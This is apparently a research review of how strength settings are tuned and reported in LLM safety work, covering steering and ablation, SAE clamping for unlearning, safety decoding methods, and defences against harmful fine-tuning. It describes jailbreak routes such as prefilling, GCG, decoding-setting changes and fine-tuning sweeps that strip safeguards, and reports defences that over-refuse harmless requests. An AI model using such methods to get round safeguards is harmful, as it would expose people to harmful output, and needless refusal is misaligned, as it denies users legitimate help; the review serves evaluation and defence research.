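In *SteeringSafety* (ICML 2026), Siu, Crispino and colleagues used the same selection procedure for ablation and steering. Their benchmark covers nine safety perspectives: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. They targeted the first five and measured side effects on the rest. The main models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

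| Method | Direction | Edit | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference between averages | Plain ablation | Every layer, at three points in each |
| ACE | Difference between averages | Affine ablation | One layer |
| CAA | Difference between averages, from multiple-choice prompts | Addition | One layer |
| PCA | Main direction in which the activations vary | Addition | One layer |
| LAT | Main direction among differences between random pairs | Addition | Several layers |

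In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, plain ablation edits the model at 96 points and affine ablation edits it at one. Comparing the two therefore tests the effect of the number of edits as well as that of the reference value.

For every method, Siu and colleagues tried every second layer from the 25th to the 80th percentile of the model's depth. For the three additive methods, they also tried whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. Ablation had no coefficient, so the layer was its only setting. They discarded any setting that produced a KL divergence above 0.1 at the last token of ordinary requests, then picked the remaining setting with the best validation score.

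They measured the intended effect as

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

over the target's datasets. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half of the remaining gap and counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 counts as 0.17. The side-effect measure, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

over all the other datasets. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, so one dataset that moves by 0.3 while nine stay still gives 0.095, whereas ten that each move by 0.03 give 0.03. Improvements count as much as losses, but a separate breakdown showed that harmful changes made up 84 percent of the total.

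Plain and affine ablation had the strongest effects on bias, while results on hallucination were modest and inconsistent. Interventions against hallucination changed normative judgement by 6.9 points and reasoning by 1.1, so a reasoning test alone would have missed most of the side effects. Even with the filter on, these interventions shifted political answers by between 25 percent to the right and 28 percent to the left, depending on the model. A KL check on ordinary requests can't detect changes that appear only on other topics.

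### What an unreported filter would have hidden

Siu and colleagues repeated the search without the filter. For hallucination, effectiveness stayed level or rose, while side effects grew in most cases and often more than doubled. The table shows every choice that changed for intrinsic hallucination (contradicting the text the model was given), with scores from the validation data.

| Method and model | Choice with filter | Score | Choice without filter | Score |
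|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM, Gemma | Layer 6 | 0.404 | Layer 12 | 0.518 |
| DIM, Qwen | Layer 9 | 0.593 | Layer 7 | 0.629 |
| PCA, Llama | Layer 14, coefficient 1 | 0.493 | Layer 14, coefficient 3 | 0.655 |
| LAT, Llama | Layer 10, coefficient 1 | 0.433 | Layer 20, coefficient −2 | 0.647 |

For PCA on Llama, the score was much higher at a coefficient of 3 than at 1, but the filter ruled out 3 because it disturbed ordinary requests. If the paper hadn't mentioned the filter, readers would see a coefficient of 1, well inside the range, and reasonably conclude that the effect peaks there and that stronger steering would do worse. They would also have no explanation for the gap in the standard results for one target on Gemma, where plain ablation failed the filter at every layer.

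The filter also restricts ablation more than additive methods. An additive method that disturbs the model too much can keep its layer and use a smaller coefficient, as PCA did, but ablation without a weight can only move to another layer. On Gemma it moved from layer 12 to layer 6 and lost most of its advantage. Removing half of the component at layer 12 might have passed the filter with a better score, but the search didn't include partial removal.

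Across all five targets and three main models, dropping the filter changed 18 of 75 choices, including seven of the 15 for plain ablation and one of the 15 for affine ablation. Plain ablation seems to have been close to the limit far more often, either because it sets the component to zero or because it edits many more points.

For the additive methods, the range of coefficients was a bigger problem than the filter. The appendix lists 120 chosen coefficients, including those for two smaller Qwen models and those from the search without the filter. Of these, 68 had a magnitude of 3 (the largest tried), 20 had a magnitude of 2, and 32 had a magnitude of 1 (the smallest nonzero value). Picking at random among the six nonzero values would put a third at ±3. The share was a third for the two bias targets (16 of 48) but three quarters for the two hallucination targets (36 of 48). By the usual check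 for choices at the edge of the range, the hallucination sweeps were too short.

The scale of the vectors is further evidence of this. Siu and colleagues gave every direction a length of one, so a coefficient of 3 adds a vector of length 3. Kelkar and colleagues needed much larger coefficients with vectors of the same length. On Gemma, 10 of the 15 coefficients chosen for additive methods were at ±3, and dropping the filter changed none of them. The range therefore limited the additive methods, and their weak results on Gemma are poor evidence that ablation is better.

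Some edge choices are probably due to noise. On Gemma, the same layer and coefficient scored 0.120 on extrinsic hallucination (unsupported factual claims) in one search and 0.125 in the other, a difference of one question out of 200. Competing methods often differed by no more than that.

### Clamping features below zero

Researchers can also ablate sparse autoencoder features by setting them to zero, or clamp them to another value. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge this way in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, and their sweep over values shows that testing only zero can be misleading.

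One experiment used a feature of Gemma 2B that responds to text about evolution and adaptation. Whenever the feature was active, the researchers set it to a fixed value between 0 and −200, then recorded the model's answer to one multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

| Clamp value | Answer to the question | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct, with probability above 0.99 | None noticeable |
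| −5 | Almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | Correct answer losing probability | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | One wrong answer, with probability above 0.99 | Very small |
| Beyond −20 | Roughly constant | Added loss on web text grows by orders of magnitude, though still low |

Accuracy on unrelated exam questions stayed steady with the feature clamped as low as −30. Researchers who tested only zero would have concluded that the feature had nothing to do with the answer. The feature's highest natural value in the biology texts was about 11, and the clamp worked only when it set the feature to nearly twice that distance below zero.

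At that distance the edit looks more like steering than removal. A model that had lost the knowledge should guess, but this one gave a particular wrong answer with certainty. Farrell and colleagues also tried intervening on random features whenever the biology features were active. On Gemma 2 2B this worked much less well than intervening on the biology features themselves, but on the older Gemma 2B, the model in the sweep, it worked about as well. General disruption of the model may therefore explain part of the effect.

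The number of clamped features is a second strength setting, and it interacts with the clamp value. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), accuracy on hazardous biology questions had already dropped sharply at a clamp strength of 25. Clamping 10 to 20 features preserved general ability at every strength, but with 30 features the stronger clamps began to damage it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) recommends no more than 50 features for its own variant of clamping.

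The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) handles these settings with a filter much like Siu and colleagues' KL check. It sweeps the number of features, the clamp value and a threshold for choosing features, keeps the runs with accuracy above 0.99 on unrelated exam subjects, and reports the lowest hazardous-knowledge score among them. The rule is explicit, so readers know the reported score is a best case under a fixed limit.

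### What an ablation paper needs to state

Readers can't judge how strong an ablation was without these details:

- the examples and layer that produced the direction, and how the authors chose the layer
- every layer, component and token position they edited
- how many directions they removed, and the rule or threshold that set the number
- the weight w, even if it is 1, and the value that replaced the removed part
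- the average push as a fraction of the activation's length, on target prompts and on ordinary ones
- any filter, with its threshold, its prompts and the number of settings it rejected

A short sweep of w at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would help even more, because it would show whether full removal lies on a flat part of the curve or close to collapse.

The paper also needs to report a collapse rate and compare ordinary answers before and after the edit, because standard scores can miss both kinds of damage. Dang and Ngo's edits changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.7 points, yet one edit substantially changed 88 percent of a model's ordinary answers. When they gave 120 collapsed answers to two widely used safety judges, one labelled 1.7 percent of them harmful and the other 98.3 percent.

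## Decoding adjustments and their weights

The strength of a decoding method is an explicit weight in the formula that sets the next token's probability, so researchers can easily sweep it. SafeDecoding reports that its method is insensitive to its settings, while a later paper found that no fixed weight was both safe and useful. These findings can both be true because the result of a sweep depends on what researchers measure at each value.

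### Combining two sets of probabilities

Xu and colleagues trained SafeDecoding's second model, which they call the expert, on at most 72 refusals of harmful requests. The method chooses a token in three steps:

1. Rank the tokens by probability in each model, and find the shortest pair of equally long top lists that share at least c tokens. The shared tokens are the candidates.
2. Give each candidate the combined value P = p + α(p′ − p), with p from the original model and p′ from the expert.
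3. Rescale the values so that they add up to one, and pick a token.

The method does this for the first m tokens of an answer, then the original model generates the rest alone. The main results use α = 3, m = 2 and c = 5, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

A weight of α = 1 gives the expert's own probabilities, so α = 3 goes far beyond them. This invented example shows the effect on three possible opening tokens.

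| Request | Token | Original | Expert | Value at α = 0.5 | Value at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Sure | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −1.30 |
| Harmful | The | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Harmful | Sorry | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 2.30 |
| Harmless | Sure | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Harmless | The | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmless | Sorry | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.80 |

At 0.5, greedy decoding picks "Sure" for both requests, though only narrowly for the harmful one. At 3, it picks "Sorry" for both, even though the original and the expert would each have answered the harmless request. "Sorry" overtakes "Sure" when α passes

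switching point = g / (g − h)

where g is the lead of "Sure" over "Sorry" in the original model and h is its lead in the expert, which is negative if the expert prefers "Sorry". The switching point is 0.52 for the harmful request and 1.4 for the harmless one, so any weight between those values handles both correctly.

If these two tokens are the only likely choices, raising α up to 1 adds refusals only on requests the expert would refuse, and raising it above 1 adds them only on requests the expert would answer. Once the opening of a response has switched to a refusal, raising α further doesn't change it. The attack success rate therefore levels off once α has passed the switching points of the attack prompts, but the model can still start refusing harmless requests with higher switching points as α increases.

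### What the 2024 sweep measured

Xu and colleagues varied α, m and c on one model, Vicuna 7B, and plotted the attack success rate and a harmfulness score from GPT-4. As each setting rose, both measures fell and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call the method insensitive to the settings when α is at least 3, m at least 2 and c at least 7. They chose the lowest α and m in those ranges, but their c of 5 is below its range.

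None of these plots shows usefulness, which the paper measured only at the chosen settings. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, Vicuna went from 6.70 to 6.63 with SafeDecoding. The expert alone scored 3.46, because it tended to refuse harmless prompts too. Switching back to the original model after two tokens therefore seems to preserve much of its usefulness. Xu and colleagues cite overcautious answers as a reason to keep m small, but a plot of MT-Bench scores against m would have shown how quickly usefulness falls as m grows.

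The paper also applies the same settings to four other models. On Dolphin, a model without safety training, the DeepInception attack still succeeded every time, and the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.04 to 3.60 out of 5. A sweep of α on Vicuna can't show whether Dolphin needed a different value or whether the method doesn't suit it.

### The 2026 re-examination

In February 2026, *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* reran SafeDecoding on several models and measured more kinds of usefulness. The harmless requests in this table were written to look malicious, and a safe partial answer counts as an answer.

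| Model | Maths problems solved, no defence (%) | With SafeDecoding (%) | Harmless requests answered, no defence (%) | With SafeDecoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 10.5 | 79.2 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5 | 68.7 | 22.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2 | 82.3 | 60.0 | 49.9 |

Vicuna answered half as many maths questions correctly, a drop that had not shown up on MT-Bench. Safety didn't always improve either. On Qwen3, SafeDecoding cut one attack's success rate from 26 to 16 percent but raised another's from 6 to 14 percent.

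The paper then tested fixed values of α in its own variant of the method, which can intervene anywhere in the answer. The variant keeps a running total of the differences between the two models' token probabilities, giving older differences less weight, and applies the formula only when the total passes a threshold. At high α, attacks mostly failed, but usefulness fell almost in proportion. At low α, usefulness stopped improving while safety kept getting worse. The paper concludes that no single value achieved both high safety and high usefulness.

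| | Xu and colleagues | *Light Alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Values of α behind the claim | 3 and above | 0 to 1 |
| Tokens adjusted | The first two | Any token at which the running total passes the threshold |
| Expert | A copy of the same model | A small model from the same family |
| Measured in the sweep | Attack success, harmfulness | Attack success, harmfulness, maths answers, harmless requests answered |

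The two claims cover different ranges of α and different outcomes. Xu and colleagues found that harm stops falling once α reaches about 3. *Light Alignment* found that between 0 and 1, each gain in safety costs some usefulness. Both papers found that harm falls as α rises in this lower range. Xu and colleagues did not measure usefulness in their sweep, so they could not have detected a tradeoff at any value of α.

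The second sweep adjusts different tokens from the original method and stops well below 3, so it doesn't test that method directly. Neither paper plots usefulness against α for the two-token version. The best evidence about that version is the rerun, in which performance was substantially worse on most measures, but the rerun doesn't show how the drop varies with α.

Another weakness of the 2026 plot is that it scores the usefulness of maths answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and which the paper calls inaccurate for mathematics. The share of harmless requests answered is a more convincing measure of usefulness. The paper states no minimum for "high" safety or usefulness, so a reader with modest requirements might find a middle value acceptable.

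The paper's remedy is to use two weights. The model rates each request on four risk scales, and the method sets α to 0.9 if the combined risk is above 5 out of 10 and to 0.1 otherwise. With this method, Vicuna solved 17.8 percent of the maths problems and answered 65 percent of the harmless requests, which is better than with SafeDecoding but worse than with no defence. The cut-off of 5 is also a strength setting, because lowering it applies the 0.9 weight to more requests.

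### What α and m depend on

The weight multiplies the difference between two models, so its effect depends on the expert, much as the effect of a steering strength depends on the length of the vector. *Light Alignment* tested Vicuna with different experts against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the prompt. The attack never succeeded with the original expert, but it succeeded 46 percent of the time with an expert trained on different data and 92 percent of the time with a much smaller one. Some experts are interchangeable, though. Xu and colleagues trained one on refusals from several models, and it worked about as well as the experts made for each model.

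The finding about m also depends on which attacks are tested. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. When the attacker supplied 10 to 40 tokens, about two thirds of these attacks on Vicuna succeeded, with or without SafeDecoding. The adjustment covers only two tokens, and by then the start of a compliant answer is already in place. Xu and colleagues tested six attacks, and in all of them the model writes its own opening. Even so, they report that 31 of 250 responses first refused and then complied. An m of 2 may therefore be enough for the attacks in their sweep but far too small for others.

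### Subtracting a harmful distribution

Contrastive methods can work with one model and two prompts. For *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one prompt to make a model refuse harmful requests and another to make it comply with them. At each token, their method subtracts one set of scores from the other:

score = s_safe − α × s_harmful

These are raw scores, not probabilities, and α means something different here. For any α below 1, the rule ranks the tokens in the same order as

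s_harmful + β × (s_safe − s_harmful), with β = 1 / (1 − α)

This has the same form as SafeDecoding's rule, with β as the weight. An α of 0.5 gives a β of 2, 0.8 gives 5 and 0.9 gives 10, so an evenly spaced grid of α values leaves wide gaps between the strong settings. As α approaches 1, whatever the two sets of scores have in common cancels out, including most of what makes a token grammatical or relevant.

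Zhao and colleagues swept α on two Llama models without safety training. On three sets of harmful requests, the share of harmless answers rose and then fell as α increased. They explain that a small α removes too little of the harmful distribution, while a large one also suppresses good tokens. They recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5. Their plot shows only the share of harmless answers, so readers can't tell whether the other answers at high α were fluent and harmful or broken text that the judge didn't count as harmless.

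Zhao and colleagues used an α of 0.5 for all seven models in the study and tested general ability only at that value. On Guanaco 7B, the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 92 to 85 percent, while the scores of the two Llama models did not fall. Results at the same α also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. When the researchers replaced the trained safe prompt with no prompt, the share of harmless answers on one test set fell from 96 to 18 percent.

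*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeCoDe, which applies the subtraction to models that read images. SafeCoDe compares the token scores for the real image with those for a copy blurred by random noise, which brings out tokens that depend on what the picture shows. A judge model then rates the situation as safe or unsafe. SafeCoDe adds a fixed amount to the score of every refusal token if the rating is unsafe, and subtracts a fixed amount if it is safe. All this happens in roughly the first five tokens.

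Adding λ to a token's score multiplies its odds by e^λ, so a boost of 2 multiplies a refusal token's odds by about 7. A larger boost must therefore produce more refusals whenever the judge labels a request unsafe, even wrongly. With the same backbone, Qwen3-VL 32B, SafeCoDe refused 6.3 percent of harmless requests when GPT-4o was the judge and 14.8 percent when a 3-billion-parameter model was. Liu and colleagues also removed each component in turn, and needless refusals rose from 6.3 to 10.7 percent without the image contrast. Removing a component compares only two weights, zero and the chosen one, so it shows that the component helps but not whether its weight is too high.

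Strong adjustments can also prevent an answer from ending properly. *Light Alignment* describes models that keep repeating the same refusal, because changing the token scores also changes how likely the model is to stop. In its example, a related method begins a harmful guide and then loops on "I cannot fulfill your request". *Light Alignment* cuts the text off soon after a refusal to avoid this. A search for refusal phrases would count the loop as a success, so sweeps over adjustment weights need a coherence check as much as steering sweeps do.

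### Temperature and top-p

Greedy decoding can make a weight look safer than it is. In the invented example, an α of 0.6 gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.38 and "The" 0.12 for the harmful request. Greedy decoding always refuses, but ordinary sampling opens with "Sure" 38 percent of the time, so an attacker with ten attempts would almost certainly get that opening at least once.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.2 cuts the chance of "Sure" from 38 to 20 percent. Top-p sampling keeps the fewest most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A top-p of 0.5 keeps only "Sorry", while 0.8 also keeps "Sure", which then has a 43 percent chance.

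Xu and colleagues found that attack success rose slightly with top-p, because sampling sometimes picks harmful tokens that the method made less likely. The effect would probably be larger at a lower α, since a weight of 3 can reduce the probability of a harmful opening to zero. Zhao and colleagues generated every answer greedily, and the method in *Light Alignment* always takes the top token, so their results may not hold for a chatbot that samples. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changing only the decoding settings jailbroke many open models.

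### A setting that limits needless interventions

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting, α, that is the largest share of safe answers the method may disturb. Unlike the weights in the methods above, α has a clear meaning before anyone runs a sweep.

The method trains a small classifier to read the model's activations and estimate the probability that the finished answer will be safe. At each step, it draws a token from the original model and accepts the token if this estimate is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise it tries up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate. Accepted tokens keep their original relative probabilities, whereas reweighting methods change the probabilities at every step.

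If the classifier were perfect, the threshold alone would limit the needless interventions:

share of safe answers disturbed ≤ τ / (1 − τ) × average of (1 − p) / p

Here p is the probability that the model's answer to a given prompt is safe, and the average is over prompts with safe answers. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.3 disturbs at most 4.8 percent of safe answers.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold τ from data. They collect safe answers from the original model and record the lowest estimate reached in each one. The method would have disturbed an answer only if that estimate fell below τ. They then pick the highest τ that would have disturbed few enough of these answers. With 860 safe answers and an α of 0.05, for example, the limit is 42. This guarantees that, on average, the method disturbs at most a fraction α of new safe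 answers from the same source, however poor the classifier is. With a poor classifier, however, the threshold must be lower, so the method stops less harm.

In tests on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, the rate of needless interventions closely followed α. On this dataset, 84 percent of the original model's answers were harmless.

| α | Harmless answers (%) | Helpful answers (%) | Answers left unchanged (%) |
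|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| 0.25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 |
| 0.45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| 0.65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 |

Allowing the method to disturb up to 5 percent of safe answers brought no measurable gain in safety. Reaching 93.5 percent safety required raising that limit to 45 percent. Researchers therefore still need a sweep to find out how much safety each limit provides. The calibration tells users in advance where on the tradeoff curve they will be but, as Einbinder and colleagues point out, it doesn't improve the tradeoff itself.

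The drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret. The judge was told to count help with a crime as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so some of the drop comes from refusals the method is meant to produce. The differences between neighbouring rows are also smaller than the standard error of about 3.5 points.

The guarantee limits how often the method disturbs safe answers, but not how many harmful answers remain. It holds only if the calibration prompts resemble those in use, and an attacker can easily send different ones. The method can also make an answer worse. In one of the paper's examples, the original model declined to discuss making Molotov cocktails, but the filtered version described what one contains.

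The sweep includes a setting at which the filter stops working as designed. At an α of 0.85 on HH-RLHF, 68 percent of answers had at least one step where all 40 candidates fell below the threshold, so the method had to accept a token that failed it. At 0.65, this happened in fewer than 10 percent of answers.

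## Safety fine-tuning: the method's settings and the later user's settings

People can train a model further after its developer releases it, either by downloading the weights or by sending data to a company's fine-tuning service. This later training can weaken the model's safety behaviour, sometimes unintentionally. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, and testing one properly takes two sweeps, one over the defence's own settings, such as the weight of the safety term in its loss, and one over the learning rate, length and data of the later training. A defence can look stable in the first sweep and fail in the second. Readers therefore need to know whose settings varied before they can interpret a claim that a method is robust to its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training).

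### Both sweeps on one defence

Many defences simulate an attack during safety training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give the general form as

defence loss = alignment loss + λ × R(θ′)

The alignment loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. The symbol θ′ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack, and R is a penalty for anything the developer doesn't want in the attacked model, such as lost refusals. The Booster defence simulates a single step of harmful training. Vaccine instead disturbs the activations during safety training, and the setting ρ limits the size of the disturbance.

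The developer fixes λ, ρ and the length of the simulated attack before release. Whoever trains the model afterwards chooses the real learning rate and number of steps. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, one step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so

largest movement of a weight ≈ learning rate × number of steps

Raising either number can take the model outside the region that the defence covers.

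In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) compared Vaccine with their own defence, RepNoise, and ran small versions of both sweeps on Vaccine. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Learning rate and number of examples | No defence | Vaccine, ρ = 1 | Vaccine, ρ = 10 | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
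|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.00003, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.00006, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.00006, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.00008, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.00008, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Raising ρ tenfold changes Vaccine's score by at most 0.05. Training on more examples at the lowest learning rate raises the score from 0.28 to 0.73, about the level of the undefended model. Someone who varied only ρ, under the mildest training, would have reported a stable defence that cuts harm by 40 percent. Security Vectors, which works only if the defender controls the later training, fails more gradually.

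### How RepNoise's developers chose three learning rates

RepNoise's loss has three parts, which preserve performance on harmless text, raise the loss on harmful answers, and push the activations on harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's scores in the table are almost flat, so the choice of learning rates matters a lot.

Rosati and colleagues explain their choice of learning rates in an appendix. Training at rates below 0.00003 didn't make the undefended model harmful, and training at 0.0005 often produced disfluent text. They picked three values between those limits "arbitrarily", for convenience and brevity. The lower limit is sound, because a low harm score doesn't show that a defence works if the same training leaves an undefended model safe. But their highest rate is well below the one that often produced disfluent text, and only 2.7 times their lowest. They searched the settings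 of their own method much more widely, over a grid with 630 possible combinations of two loss weights, a learning rate and a number of passes through the data.

The appendix also gives results at eight more learning rates, where RepNoise's score never exceeds 0.16. Two of its zero scores come from disfluent text, at learning rates where the undefended model wrote fluent harmful answers. An attacker has little use for a model that writes disfluent text, but the disfluency doesn't show that the defended model would still refuse.

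These extra rates skip from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and the defence fails at a rate between the two. Another appendix reports a harm score of 0.74 there, as high as without any defence. Rosati and colleagues say they left this result out of the main text because they wanted to show settings at which other methods succeeded. Making two passes instead of one also defeated RepNoise at the highest rate in the table. At that rate, the defence survived three passes with one random seed but failed after one pass with another. Rosati and colleagues reported results from a single seed, without averages over seeds, because the results varied so much.

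The result also depended on the data used in the later training. Training on 100 examples from the dataset used for the defence left the harm score at 0.06, while 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions raised it to 0.74. The paper reports all of this, and a footnote in the main text warns that stronger attacks can succeed. But a reader who looked only at the main table would conclude that later training hardly affects the defence.

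### Antidote and the retests that followed

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested four defences across a range of settings for the later training. They mixed harmful examples into the data for an ordinary task, as a user of a fine-tuning service might. They varied the learning rate with the number of passes fixed at 20, then varied the number of passes with the learning rate fixed. Models defended with Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa or LDIFS tended to become more harmful as either setting rose, even though Lisa and LDIFS restrict the later training itself. Huang and colleagues called this the "hyper-parameter sensitivity issue". They also found that users need a fairly high learning rate and enough passes to learn their task, so the defences fail at settings that honest users would choose.

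Huang and colleagues then used one default setting and varied the share of harmful examples from zero to half. With ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 73.5 percent of answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 72.3 percent with RepNoise and 73.7 percent with Vaccine. RepNoise did much worse here than in its own paper, partly because of the learning rate, but also because the training made 20 passes instead of one and started from a model that Huang and colleagues had aligned themselves.

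The paper's own method, Antidote, acts after the user has finished training. It finds the weights that matter most for harmful text and sets them to zero, so in principle the user's settings don't matter. With Antidote, an average of 60.9 percent of answers were still harmful, which was the best result but far from safe. Antidote has its own strength setting, the share of weights to remove, which was 20 percent by default and 5 percent for mathematics.

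Zloczower and colleagues describe another retest, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Qi, Wei and colleagues. It covered RepNoise and TAR, a defence that trains the model against simulated attacks. Changing the random seed, the training code, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, had called it the first method robust under "the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That claim was limited to the paper's own tests, and the robustness did not carry over to others.

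### Searching for the worst case

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, search over the later training settings instead of fixing them. They tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which train only on harmless text. For eight of the nine, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run 40 trials for each model and attack, with an algorithm that uses earlier results to pick the next settings. The learning rate ranges from 0.000001 to 0.001 and the length from 16 to 1,024 steps. The search also covers the schedule and the prompt format.
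2. Score each trial for harm with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly an answer meets a harmful request, and for ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.
3. Discard trials that lose more than 10 percent of the model's original accuracy.
4. Report the most harmful trial that remains.

The ninth attack, which alters the model's internal representations of the prompt, took too much compute to sweep.

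Without the limit on lost accuracy, the search can select a broken model. In one case, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on ten-option questions fell from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model may comply with harmful requests but give little help.

All 21 models, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 for harm under at least one attack. The TAR defence lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. After malicious tampering, the model with TAR refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average, while the undefended model refused 10 percent, so TAR gave some resistance. But before tampering, its exam accuracy was only about 18 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. It often failed to answer with a letter, and its score rose only to 24 percent when a judge graded the content of its answers instead.

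Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves on three models, mostly with the published settings, though they had to change some. For a defence called SDD, the published learning rate had little effect, so they used one 40 times higher. Four of the seven defences ended with an average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the three models. Two others cut exam accuracy on the Llama models to between 7 and 9 percent, below what guessing would give, and their harm scores still averaged at least 0.70.

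Default settings may make a defence look weaker than it is, and some defences were designed for weaker attacks. To check this, the researchers combined both sweeps for Booster and for TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR. Weak attacks used 2 percent harmful data and at most 64 steps. The researchers first found the most harmful weak attack on each undefended model, then tuned each defence against that attack over 30 trials. Finally, they searched again for the most harmful weak and strong attacks on the defended models.

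| Later training | Defence and model | Harm score, default settings | Harm score, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Booster, Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Weak | Booster, Llama 3 8B base | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Weak | TAR-V, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Strong | Both defences, all three models | 0.82 or more | 0.82 or more |

Tuning the defences' settings helped against weak training, and in five of six cases it also reduced how much general ability the model lost to the defence. No tuned defence withstood strong training. These results don't settle whether tuning could help there, because the researchers tuned only against weak training, and 30 trials is a small number for Booster's 12 settings. But a developer who releases weights can't stop anyone from using strong training.

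The search is also limited because it fixed the number of training examples at 1,350. In a side test on one model, using more data produced a more harmful result. The paper also cites a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, who observed that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. In tests by outside researchers, the best defences resisted several hundred steps.

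### Harm as training continues

Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints during each training run, from the first step to step 3,375, because a test with one stopping point can't show whether a defence blocks harmful training or only slows it down. They applied six defences to each of four models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates that spanned a factor of ten. They did 72 runs with a defence and 12 without one for comparison. At every checkpoint they measured harm with StrongREJECT and ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

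In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. Some rises were as small as 0.022, so comparing the defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most defended runs, harm rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so any delay was usually short.

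The next table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Dashes mark values that the paper shows only in a graph.

| Defence and model | Harm at release | Harm at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | — | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | — | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

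With Vaccine, the attacker gets a model that is both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP aims to make harmful training destroy the model's general ability, but here ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. VAA on Qwen3 comes closer to that outcome. Ability dropped to roughly the level of guessing, while harm peaked at 0.363 and then fell, so anyone looking only at the harm curve would have thought the model was recovering its safety.

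VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the pattern, since harm stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defence had already lowered the model's ability score by more than a third, from 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr to 0.425 at release. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the training lasted only three passes, and that longer training might still break this defence.

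Each run used one seed, and the attack used one dataset. The early checkpoints of a long run understate what a short attack could do, because the learning rate was still rising for the first 337 steps. An attacker who planned a short run would use a schedule suited to that length, so testing short attacks properly would need separate runs.

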